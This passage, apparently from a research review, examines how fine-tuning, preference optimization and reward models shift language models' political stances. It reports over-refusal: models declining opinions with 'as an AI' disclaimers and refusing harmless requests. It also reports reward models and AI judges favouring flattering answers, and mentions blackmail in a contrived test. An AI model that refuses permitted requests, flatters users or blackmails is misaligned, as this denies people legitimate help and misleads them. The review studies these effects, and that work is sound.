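Bhatia and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models, with supervision, on one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 English examples from real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 tasks with answers, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generated from 175 human-written examples. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and neither was built to teach values.

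On immigration, training Llama 3 3B on WildChat raised the share of neutral answers by 38 points, and the share was close to its peak after 9 percent of the training. Training the same model on Alpaca raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and support for immigration by 15 points. The other models and topics showed a similar contrast.

One of the questions is whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration". The Qwen3 4B base model answered no, because immigrants enrich communities and contribute to the economy. After training on WildChat, its answer began with a disclaimer that as an AI it has no personal opinions, then gave the arguments on each side. After training on Alpaca, the model answered no again, in three sentences.

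The models seem to have copied the stances of their training examples. When Bhatia and colleagues classified samples of the training data, 72.3 percent of the WildChat examples were neutral, while 67 percent of the Alpaca examples supported the topic. In a sample of WildChat's neutral answers, 62 percent were written in the style of a refusal. The habit of declining to give an opinion came from GPT-3.5, so anyone who trains on WildChat passes it on, whether or not OpenAI intended it. For these developers, the shift towards neutrality is a side effect, though some may welcome it.

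The reason for Alpaca's effect is less clear. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that machine-written datasets tend to contain agreeable answers. That doesn't fit the Qwen answer above, which supports immigration by disagreeing with the question. Another possibility is that Alpaca carries over the opinions of text-davinci-003, which Santurkar and colleagues found to be closer to those of liberals than to those of conservatives.

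This comparison can't establish that refusals caused the neutrality, because WildChat is also five times as large as Alpaca, comes from real users and covers different subjects. A better test would remove only the refusal-style answers from WildChat and train the same base model on the rest.

### A harmlessness dataset that barely moved stances

The most direct test of whether harmlessness training changes political stances used HH-RLHF, the public dataset of human comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected to make a model helpful and harmless. Bhatia and colleagues further trained the Llama 3 3B model they had already trained on WildChat, using about 61,000 of these comparisons and applying PPO, DPO and SimPO (simple preference optimization) separately. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't measure answers against the starting model, and its training signal weakens once the preferred answer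 scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

With all three methods, the shares of the model's answers that supported abortion, opposed it or stayed neutral remained almost flat throughout. Training on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset of about the same size, also changed little. If training on ordinary comparisons of harmful and harmless answers pushed models to the left, this experiment should have had a fair chance of detecting it.

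The evidence for this result is limited, given its importance. For HH-RLHF, Bhatia and colleagues published only one graph, covering one small model and one topic, although they report that stances were stable on every topic they examined. They also used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons together, which could have diluted any effect of the harmlessness comparisons.

A bigger problem is that the starting model was already mostly neutral about abortion. In a later experiment, further training cut its share of neutral answers on the topic by 86 points, so that share must have been at least 86 percent. Training on HH-RLHF could therefore have raised it by at most 14 points, which would have made it hard to see whether harmlessness training makes models more evasive. The test is better evidence that this dataset doesn't push a model towards one side than that it doesn't increase evasion.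 Repeating it on the Alpaca-trained model, which took sides more often, would be more informative about evasion.

### Why the comparisons had so little effect

Preference optimization trains a model on the contrast between two answers, so a stance that both answers share has little effect on the model. Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the two answers shared a stance in most HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback pairs.

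To check, they estimated the stances of both answers in each pair and measured the distance between them. The distance is 0 when the stances are identical and about 1.41 when one answer clearly supports the topic and the other clearly opposes it. If the preferred answer scored 10 percent support, 80 percent neutral and 10 percent oppose, and the rejected one scored 15, 75 and 10, the distance would be only 0.07. In both HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the distance was very small for most pairs. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style.

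Even when the average gap is small, the few pairs with a large gap could tilt the model if raters consistently preferred the left-leaning answer in them. Here, there were evidently too few such pairs, or raters' preferences in them were too inconsistent, to tilt the model.

### Training on pairs that disagree

To find out whether the methods or the data were responsible, Bhatia and colleagues built preference pairs with a clear difference in stance. They took 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics from the two preference datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer supporting the topic and one opposing it for each prompt. The supporting answer was always the preferred one in one version of the data, and the opposing answer was in the other. The table shows the change, in points, in the share of Llama 3 3B's answers that took the rewarded side after WildChat.

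| Topic | PPO, support rewarded | PPO, opposition rewarded | DPO, support rewarded | DPO, opposition rewarded | SimPO, support rewarded | SimPO, opposition rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −1 | +1 | +84 | +90 | +43 | 0 |
| Immigration | 0 | +8 | +53 | +46 | +15 | +2 |
| Progressive economic policy | −2 | +6 | +77 | +63 | +34 | +1 |
| Climate action | +5 | +4 | +44 | +57 | +24 | +2 |
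| Death penalty | 0 | +14 | +30 | +81 | −1 | −1 |

DPO could make a mostly neutral model argue for or against abortion. PPO hardly changed the model's stances, and SimPO shifted them only towards support, and not on every topic. Preference optimization can therefore change stances a great deal, so their stability under HH-RLHF is more likely due to the data than to a general weakness of the method. However, the constructed dataset also contained only prompts on the 11 topics, so its effect may come partly from that narrow focus and not only from the contrast between answers.

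Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO strengthens a model's existing stance more easily than it installs the opposite one, because its formula measures every change against the starting model. The Llama results support this only in part, since the model moved further against abortion than in favour of it. The Qwen3 4B results fit better. DPO moved that model 56 points towards support for immigration and 16 towards opposition, 75 points towards support for progressive economic policy and 23 towards opposition, and 50 points towards opposition to the death penalty and 16 towards support. In each case the model moved much further towards the position more common on the American left, although the two versions of the data contained the same answers with the labels swapped. A developer who trains a model on equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing preference data therefore can't assume that the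 two will cancel out.

PPO's weak effect on stances depends on its settings and the model it starts from. Stances moved more when Bhatia and colleagues reduced PPO's penalty for departing from the starting model. PPO also had a larger effect on a model that had started from Alpaca, raising its opposition to immigration by 37 points. That figure may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical drift magnitudes for two different models, probably because of a copying error.

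GPT-4o's labels are another source of uncertainty. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label to 93 percent of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on the choice of judge. But the three labels can't show when an answer presents both sides and still favours one. After DPO on pairs that favoured immigration, Qwen3 4B still gave both sides of the question about closing the gates, with three sentences for closing them and five against. A judge could reasonably label that answer neutral.

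### Eleven mixtures of Democratic and Republican answers

Real training data rarely favor one side in every example, so the effect of a partial imbalance matters more in practice. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the imbalance directly in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* They chose 200 Pew survey questions on which the most common Democratic and Republican answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. They set aside half for testing and rewrote each of the others in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 training examples. They then made eleven versions of the data, increasing the share of examples with the Democratic answer from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10 and using the Republican answer in the rest. They did the same for two levels of education and for evangelical Protestants versus everyone else.

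Liu and colleagues trained three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) along five paths: SFT alone, or SFT followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The models trained on an even mixture in every stage except the last.

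The agreement score compares how often a finished model gives each party's answer. If D is the number of questions on which it gives the Democratic answer and R the number on which it gives the Republican one, then

agreement = D / (D + R).

The amplification score measures how much more lopsided the model is than its data. If p is the Democratic share of the training examples, the score is agreement − p when p is above one half and p − agreement when p is below one half. A model trained on 70 percent Democratic answers with an agreement score of 84 percent would have an amplification score of 14 points. The table gives the scores for the party questions, averaged over the three models and the eight uneven mixtures between 10 and 90 percent.

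| Training path | Questions covered in training | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.1 | −0.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | +17.1 | −1.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | +8.8 | −3.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | +3.4 | −6.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | +14.3 | −4.7 |

The models exaggerated the imbalance on questions that the data covered. On new questions, they were on average about as lopsided as the data, or somewhat less so. Even where the score was negative, the models had learned something about the new questions, since their agreement scores rose with the share of Democratic answers in training, especially between 30 and 70 percent.

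Part of the amplification comes from the test format. Liu and colleagues recorded only the option to which a model gave the highest probability, which magnifies a slight preference, as in other forced-choice tests. When they used the full probabilities instead, amplification was smaller on every path, with the largest drop for SFT alone, but it did not disappear.

Models on all three training paths gave about as many Democratic answers as Republican ones, but they differed in confidence. On a scale where 0 means equal probabilities and 1 means certainty, models scored below 0.25 after SFT on an even mixture, about 0.7 after SFT and DPO, and over 0.9 with GRPO added as a third stage. A user who repeatedly asked a model trained with DPO the same question would nearly always get an answer from the same side.

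Amplification largely disappeared when Liu and colleagues trained the models to write out their reasoning before choosing an option. Models trained on more Democratic answers still gave more of them, but the share they gave matched the share in the training data fairly closely. This matters for newer assistants, many of which reason before they answer. But the reasoning in the training examples came from GPT-5.4, which was instructed to justify an answer chosen in advance, so the experiment may not represent how assistants ordinarily learn to reason about politics.

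Amplification persisted when Liu and colleagues mixed in examples of general tasks, trained all of a model's parameters instead of a small added set, or started from models that already followed instructions. But their "Democratic" and "Republican" answers are simplifications, because on many questions the two parties' answers were distributed similarly and only the most common answer differed.

### Undoing a preference

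Liu and colleagues also tried to reverse preferences they had created. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Republican answers alone, which brought its agreement score to 0, and then trained it again on mixtures that contained some Democratic answers.

A second round of SFT on a mixture of 60 percent Democratic and 40 percent Republican answers produced a model that sided mostly with Democrats. DPO and GRPO on the same mixture left the model siding mostly with Republicans. To make the model roughly balanced, SFT needed 50 percent Democratic answers and DPO needed 70 percent. GRPO did not balance it even when every rewarded answer was Democratic.

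GRPO failed because it compares each answer's reward with the average for its group of eight. If the model gives the Republican option all eight times and only the Democratic option earns a reward, every answer scores zero, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing. GRPO can only strengthen an answer that the model sometimes gives. Liu and colleagues found a hint of this when they started from a model trained only on Democratic answers. Its agreement score was 0.98, slightly short of complete, and GRPO brought it to a roughly even split when at least 80 percent of the rewarded answers were Republican.

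SFT could restore balance from all eleven starting points, always with a mixture that was 40 to 60 percent Democratic. Combining DPO and GRPO was much less reliable. When DPO came first, no final mixture restored balance for 4 of the 11 starting points in Llama, 5 in Qwen and 8 in OLMo. When GRPO came first, the failures were 3, 7 and 0, so the better order depended on the model.

A reversed preference can also be easy to undo. Liu and colleagues took models that had started out Republican and become Democratic in a second training stage, then halved the parameter changes from that stage. On average, the models returned to the Republican answer on 59 percent of the questions where they had given the Democratic one. Models that had been Democratic from the start switched on 1 percent. Two models can therefore have the same score on a political test but differ in how easily later training would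 change that score.

Both studies found SFT to be the strongest influence, but both also gave SFT the highest learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes a model. Liu and colleagues used a rate 40 times as high for SFT as for DPO and GRPO. Bhatia and colleagues used a rate 20 times as high for DPO as for PPO and SimPO. These settings are conventional, so the results are a reasonable guide to the methods' effects in normal use, but they are weaker evidence that the formulas themselves cause the differences. The same rate can have different effects under different methods, so training each method at several rates would help to separate the effect of the formula from that of the rate.

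### A test on Gemini

The models in these experiments have at most 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading assistants. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) describes a test on much larger models. The researchers put the base versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash through only the SFT stage of Gemini's normal training, then compared them with the public versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning.

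The two kinds of model had very similar results on every safety test, including tests of how often they complied with harmful requests and how often they refused harmless requests that looked harmful. Most of Gemini's tendency to refuse too much therefore seems to be in place by the end of SFT. Google DeepMind calls the post informal, doesn't extend the claim to other companies' models, and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

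None of the tests concerned politics, and reinforcement learning could have changed the model's stance on taxes without changing its refusal rates. Still, the result suggests that the stage that moved stances most in small models also determines when a large model refuses.

### Refusal examples in SFT data

These experiments suggest that harmlessness training is most likely to change a model's stances during SFT. Unlike a preference pair, an SFT example has no second answer to cancel out a political remark attached to a refusal. If a refusal to write a hateful joke about immigrants ends with the statement that an AI has no opinions, the model may learn to claim that it has no opinions on immigration in general, as the models trained on WildChat apparently did.

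The direction of the shift therefore depends on how the refusals are written, and refusing doesn't in itself favour the left. A dataset of short, plain refusals might only make a model more neutral or more evasive. If 70 percent of the political remarks in a set of refusals lean the same way, the results of Liu and colleagues suggest that the model could lean that way more than 70 percent of the time on the subjects those remarks cover. However, Liu and colleagues trained models on answers to survey questions, and it isn't yet known whether remarks attached to refusals have the same effect.

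Refusals also make up a small part of most SFT data. The safety collection CoCoNot accounts for about half a percent of the examples in the Olmo 3 recipe. Liu and colleagues diluted their opinion data with at most about 15,000 general-task examples, so the 2,500 party examples would still have been at least a seventh of the total. It is unknown whether political content moves stances at all when it makes up only half a percent of the data. It might have a larger effect than its share suggests if it is the only part of the data that touches on contested issues.

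Training examples with no political content can also pass on a political lean. Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B models to favour one political side, then had them answer 5,000 questions on maths, general knowledge or common sense. Smaller models trained on these answers shifted towards their teacher model's side with all three kinds of question, and even when the smaller model came from a different company. The teachers had strong preferences by design, so an ordinary assistant would probably pass on less. But a developer who uses an older model to write harmless answers for training could pass on some of that model's lean even after removing every political remark.

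Deleting the offending examples may not be enough to correct a political tilt. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing examples of unwanted behaviour from SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. The behaviours it examined included blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about the date, but none was political. In the experiments closest to this problem, adding examples has worked better. Liu and colleagues restored balance with a second round of SFT on an even mixture, and López-Ávila and colleagues greatly reduced wrong refusals of political questions by adding permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones. A developer whose refusals had tilted a model might keep the refusals, remove the political remarks from them, and add calm answers to ordinary requests from both sides.

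## Political preferences in reward models

Ordinary preference data hardly changed political stances in those experiments. Yet reward models trained on such data often favour one political side when researchers test their scores directly. Even a slight preference in those scores can influence every answer used to train the assistant during reinforcement learning.

### How a small reward gap grows

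If reinforcement learning balanced reward perfectly against the penalty for departing from the starting model, the probability of an answer y to a prompt x would end up as

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward, and Z rescales the results so that they add up to 1. β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to π₀. Many papers use β for the inverse, the weight of the penalty for moving away from π₀, and divide the reward by it. The DPO formula given earlier uses β in this second sense.

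The formula multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(β × the reward gap). Suppose a model is equally likely to argue for and against a wealth tax, and the reward model scores the argument in favour 0.5 higher. With β at 2, the odds become exp(1), or about 2.7 to 1, so the model will argue for the tax about 73 percent of the time.

Under the formula that links rewards to human choices, a gap of 0.5 corresponds to judges who prefer the left-wing answer 62 percent of the time. The assistant can end up far more one-sided than those judges:

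| β | Argues for the tax | Argues against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 4 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 99% | 1% |

The size of the shift also depends on the starting model. With β at 2, the same gap would move a model that already argues for the tax 90 percent of the time to 96 percent, and one that does so 1 percent of the time to only 2.7 percent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove more generally that the shift almost disappears when the starting model nearly always gives the same answer.

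They also show that the average reward gap can predict the wrong direction when optimisation is strong. In an invented example, every left-wing answer scores 0.5, while nine in ten right-wing answers score 0 and the tenth scores 2. Left-wing answers have the higher average, 0.5 against 0.2. If the two sides start out equally likely and β, the strength of optimisation, is 0.5, the trained model gives left-wing answers 52 percent of the time. When β is 2, it gives them only 30 percent of the time, because stronger optimisation gives much more weight to the few right-wing answers with very high scores.

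Shapira and colleagues tested the mechanism on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each prompt, public reward models scored 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the endorsements scored higher on average. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. This increased agreement with the user on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The prompts concerned facts rather than politics, but the mathematics does not depend on the subject.

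### Reward models and partisan statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) appear to have been the first to directly measure political preference in reward models, in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of statements, each pairing a left-wing and a right-wing position on the same topic in a similar style and length. They then scored the statements with three public reward models, one of which had been trained on HH-RLHF. All three gave the left-wing statements higher scores on average. The larger models leaned further left, but the three also differed in their training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

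Standard preference data mix helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. To study truthfulness alone, Fulay and colleagues trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones. Their four datasets covered science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and simple facts written by AI. They trained Pythia base models of three sizes on each dataset, and 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset favoured the left.

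Hagendorff cites this result to support the claim that honesty implies a left lean. It does not bear directly on harmlessness, because Fulay and colleagues trained no models on harmlessness data. The experiment also lacks a neutral control, such as Pythia models trained to reward something irrelevant like correct spelling. If those models also favoured the left, truthfulness would not be the cause.

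Fulay and colleagues tested two explanations for the lean. One was that the truthfulness data contained political material. They found some in about 2 percent of the misconceptions dataset and in less than 1 percent of each of the other datasets. This material included 35 science questions about climate change. The lean remained after they removed the political material.

The other explanation was that the reward models were responding to style. If false statements and right-wing statements both contain more words such as "not", a reward model could learn to score both lower. The researchers tested this with a simple program that uses only sequences of up to three words. Its scores leaned the same way as the reward models' on the AI-written facts, but showed no clear relationship to them on the other three datasets. Style in this narrow sense therefore explains the results on at most one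 of the four datasets.

Some of the political pairs differ in tone, which the program could not detect. In the pair on clean energy, the left-wing statement is a hopeful one about jobs and a sustainable future, while the right-wing statement is a complaint about distorted markets and wasted money. A reward model that scores hopeful sentences higher on any subject would therefore score the left-wing statement higher.

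The lean also varied by topic. For each topic, the table shows the average reward of the left-wing statements minus that of the right-wing ones. Each figure is the sum of the overall effect and the topic's coefficient in the researchers' regression. A negative number means the right-wing statements scored higher.

| Topic | Reward models trained on human preferences | Reward models trained on truthfulness |
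|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 | 0.07 |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Labour unions | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| Death penalty | 0.48 | −0.15 |
| Immigration | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Taxation | −0.13 | −0.03 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so only the signs and the order of topics are comparable. Both kinds of model favoured the right on taxation, although the margin in the first column is small enough to be due to chance. Among the models trained on truthfulness, the largest left lean was on labour unions, where values matter at least as much as facts. This counts against the idea that these models lean left simply because the evidence supports left-wing positions. The two kinds of model favoured opposite sides on the death penalty. An emphasis on avoiding harm in the human preference data could explain this difference, but so could the different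 base models.

### Values inherited from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model to output a score. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the choice of starting model has a lasting effect. They studied ten leading public reward models, each built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer.

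In earlier work, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The larger study found the same contrast across 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the scores reflect values.

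These differences are about values and don't correspond to parties. On a dictionary of words for the five moral foundations, the Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Conservatives give more weight than liberals to authority, loyalty and sanctity, so each family partly matches both political sides. The evidence is also weaker for these words. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher as the greatest thing also ranked them higher as the worst thing, so it may rank those words higher whatever the question.

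Christian and colleagues traced the contrast between love and freedom to the underlying language models, including versions with no assistant training. They also trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, it took roughly 100,000 pairs to overcome the difference, and even that many did not close the gap between either family and models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Two reward models from other researchers still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method was designed to preserve the base model's abilities and may have preserved its values too.

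If political preferences are as persistent as these values, a reward model trained only on Bai and colleagues' roughly 42,000 harmlessness comparisons could keep much of its base model's political lean. Any shift this caused would be incidental, since a different base model would have avoided it.

Base models may also account for part of the left-wing lean that Fulay and colleagues found in reward models, but this explanation fits their truthfulness experiment less well. The base model Pythia slightly favoured limits on migration in tests by Ceron and colleagues, yet the reward models built on it favoured the left on immigration. Repeating the truthfulness training on several base models would show how much each one contributes to the lean.

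### A newer measurement that seems to disagree

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven public reward models with 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. Elle converted each model's rewards for the possible answers into probabilities, then measured how far these were from each group's answers. The models were closest to people from the South with less formal education and matched people with more extreme ideologies poorly. The order of the groups by closeness was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. One of the seven, UltraRM, was also among the three that favoured the left in the tests by Fulay and colleagues.

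The two results are compatible because Elle's measure depends on both which side a group takes and how divided it is. Suppose a question has a left-wing and a right-wing answer, and liberals choose the left-wing one 90 percent of the time, moderates 60 percent and conservatives 30 percent. A reward gap of 0.5 towards the left converts to a 62 percent probability of the left-wing answer, which is closest to the moderates' figure. If an assistant initially chose both answers equally often, training it on those rewards with β at 4 would make it choose the left-wing answer 88 percent of the time, which is closest to the liberals' figure. Less educated respondents may rank highly for a similar reason, if their answers are more evenly spread.

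Elle also found that telling a reward model to answer as a member of a given group had very little effect on its opinions, so a developer probably can't remove a lean by adding an instruction to the prompt. Elle collected most of the data in the third quarter of 2024, and both studies describe public reward models from that period or earlier. The private reward models behind the leading assistants of 2026 may differ.

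### The politics of human raters

Human judgements are the most obvious source of a political lean. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive 15 social media posts were. The researchers screened recruits for political diversity, but 59 percent were liberal and only 29 percent conservative. Conservatives rated posts prejudiced against Black people as less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37), and posts in African American English as more offensive. Both white and Black participants nevertheless gave the prejudiced posts high offensiveness ratings on average.

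A correlation of −0.37 accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in ratings. Beliefs about race predicted the ratings better than political leaning did. A second study used 571 posts, with fewer raters per post. Beliefs about race and hate speech still predicted ratings of the prejudiced posts, but Sap and colleagues report no significant effect of political leaning.

Training could turn a modest political imbalance among raters into a larger one in the assistant's answers. Suppose that, in a pool with the same political make-up as this one, liberals prefer the left-wing of two answers 70 percent of the time, conservatives prefer the right-wing one 70 percent of the time, and everyone else is evenly split. The pool would prefer the left-wing answer 56 percent of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24. If the assistant gave each answer half the time before training, it would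 afterward give the left-wing one 62 percent of the time with β at 2 and 72 percent with β at 4.

Experiments that trained models on different groups' judgements found smaller effects than this example might suggest. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives rated the same answers as more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, but political leaning had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping. They then used DPO to train two versions of each of seven models, one on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness and one on conservatives'. The versions trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness, and toxicity did not differ significantly.

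All the prompts in that study concerned gender, and the researchers did not test the finished models' political stances. The study is good evidence that raters' politics can measurably affect a model's manner, but it does not show whether they affect its views on taxes or immigration.

Party differences may be larger when the material is politically contested. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), people rated comments on LGBTQ+ news. Democrats and independents agreed with each other more than either did with Republicans, and raters' party affected their ratings more than their sexual orientation did. Models trained separately on each party's labels reproduced some of this disagreement, but they agreed with one another more than the raters had. These models only label comments, but reward models learn from human judgements in much the same way.

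The make-up of a rating pool is a poor predictor of what a system learns from it. Sap and colleagues found that the toxicity classifier Perspective gave anti-Black posts scores more like those of raters with strongly racist beliefs than those of other raters. Developers therefore need to test the trained reward model as well as survey the raters.

### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge can compare answers against written principles, and the best-controlled test of changing those principles found no effect on which political side a model favoured. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports this test, which compared two models that Anthropic trained identically except for the principles. One set was Anthropic's own. The other came from statements that a sample of Americans wrote and voted on, and it put more weight on objectivity and impartiality. About half of the ideas appeared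 in both sets.

On survey questions, the two models did not differ measurably in how well they matched conservatives relative to liberals. The model with the public's principles matched every political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. It was also more likely to answer controversial questions that evidence can settle, such as whether the moon landing was faked. The public's principles seem to have affected when the model gave an opinion, but not which side it favored.

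The experiment could not detect a political lean in the AI judge, because both models learned from judgements made in the same way. If the judge favoured left-wing answers under both sets of principles, both models would have moved left together and the comparison would have shown no difference. Neither set was partisan, so the result also doesn't rule out an effect from partisan principles.

Other evidence suggests that AI judges do have political leanings. Hagendorff cites research in which language models rated left-leaning news outlets as more credible and objective than right-leaning ones. A judge told to prefer well-sourced answers could therefore give higher rewards to answers that cite left-leaning outlets. Whether that would be a bias depends on how accurate the outlets are, which the ratings don't measure.

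Judges can also misplace the political centre. The judges that Khetan and Khetan used scored a balanced answer as left-leaning. If a developer rewarded answers for scoring close to zero on their scale, training would push a balanced assistant to the right.

AI judges may also reward agreement with the user more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as flattery or vagueness. Three commercial models used as judges preferred the flattering answer roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. On political questions, this preference would train the assistant to give left-wing answers to left-wing users and right-wing answers to right-wing users.

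The same study suggests that training a reward model can magnify small patterns in human choices before the assistant learns from it. Five style features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's preferences and +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences. If writers on one political side used a favoured style more often, their positions could also receive higher rewards.

One remedy is to build the reward from separate written criteria, each with its own weight. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) argues that this makes the reward easier to correct, because a developer can find the criterion causing a problem and change its weight. It is also harder for the reward model to learn a bias that depends on information outside the criteria. The researchers tested the approach on the tendency to judge a text more favorably after the user says they like it. A strong enough penalty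 reduced this effect below its level in the comparison models but did not eliminate it.

To prevent other biases, they suggest fixing in advance whether each criterion can raise or lower the reward. They make an exception for two criteria about political arguments, where human feedback determines the direction. Under this design, the raters' political preferences could still enter the reward, but the developer could see them in the weights.

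### Why a lean in the rewards may not show

The training runs on HH-RLHF may have shown so little movement partly because training can only reward answers that the assistant produces, and a mostly neutral assistant seldom writes the bluntly partisan statements that Fulay and colleagues scored.

Suppose that an assistant gives a neutral answer 90 percent of the time, a left-wing one 5 percent and a right-wing one 5 percent. Suppose also that the reward model scores left-wing answers 0.5 above right-wing ones, with neutral answers halfway between. With β at 2, the assistant would end up 89 percent neutral, 8 percent left-wing and 3 percent right-wing. The change would be barely visible on a graph of free-text answers, but the left-wing share of answers that take a side would rise from 50 to 73 percent, as in the wealth tax example. A forced-choice test that ruled out neutral answers could therefore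 show a large shift in the same assistant.

The training method may also matter. DPO and SimPO use no separate reward model, so they avoid any political lean that a reward model inherits from its base model. With PPO, a strong penalty for departing from the starting model makes β small, which reduces the effect of any gap.

The training runs are better evidence of what users see, because they measured an assistant's own answers. A more informative experiment would measure the political lean of a reward model, use that model to train an assistant that often takes sides, and compare the assistant's answers at several values of β.

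## How narrow training spreads to unrelated political issues

Harmlessness data rarely mention tax or trade, but training on this data might still change a model's answers about both. A change in stance on issues that the training data did not cover is called spillover. If spillover is strong, training a model on refusals could shift its politics even if the developer first removed every political remark from them.

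### From one opinion to the rest

The argument that harmlessness training causes spillover has four steps:

1. In the text that models learn from, opinions, tone and identity go together. An American who writes warmly about labour unions is more likely than average to support gun control.
2. A model that predicts this text well has learned those connections, so it can guess from a few sentences what else their author would write.
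3. Training on example answers makes the model write more like the kind of person who would give them, including on other subjects.
4. Refusals and cautious answers are more typical of people on one political side, probably the left.

Experiments support the first three steps, at least for some kinds of data. The fourth is still a conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested it directly by training a model on refusals with no political content and then asking it about unrelated contested issues.

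A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that step. Suppose the model starts out treating the assistant as equally likely to be a left-wing or a right-wing author, and each training example updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × P(example | left-wing author) / P(example | right-wing author)

If a left-wing author is 1.1 times as likely as a right-wing one to have written each refusal, ten independent refusals raise the odds that the author is left-wing from even to 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6 to 1. If the left-wing author would support a wealth tax 80 percent of the time and the right-wing one 20 percent, the model's support rises from 50 to 63 percent, although no example mentioned tax. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, and refusals resemble one another too much to count as independent evidence. But if both authors are equally likely to have written each refusal, more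 refusals don't shift the model toward either side.

The ratio may be close to 1 for plain refusals, because the people who most often decline requests in careful language are perhaps receptionists, lawyers and civil servants, who keep politics out of their work. A model that imitated them would become more neutral, and Bhatia and colleagues observed this shift after training models on WildChat, which contains many refusal-style answers. The conjecture is more plausible for refusals that give reasons. For example, an explanation that a joke would harm a marginalised group uses language more common on the American left.

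Training a model to refuse some requests can make it refuse others. López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political manipulation, and it began refusing safe requests as well. However, a model can become less willing to answer without changing its political leaning.

### Economics answers that changed views on crime

The best evidence that training a model on a narrow set of opinions can change its opinions on other issues comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They prepared a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer to each of 200 economics questions. On the best tax base, the right-leaning answer stresses the damage that taxes on capital do to investment. The left-leaning answer stresses how concentrated wealth is and calls for an end to lower rates on capital gains. The balanced answer weighs efficiency,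 fairness and the cost of administration. All three are in dry academic prose and contain nothing a moderation filter would catch.

The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate copy of GPT-4.1 on each set. They then asked the copies about ten other subjects, and a GPT-4.1 judge scored every answer from 0 (right-wing) to 1 (left-wing). The table shows how the scores changed from the original model's on five of those subjects.

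| Subject | After right-leaning economics | After left-leaning economics | After balanced economics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Education | −0.21 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

Across all ten subjects, the average shift was 0.19 to the right and 0.17 to the left. Answers to nonpolitical questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed, and scores on a math test stayed within a point of the original.

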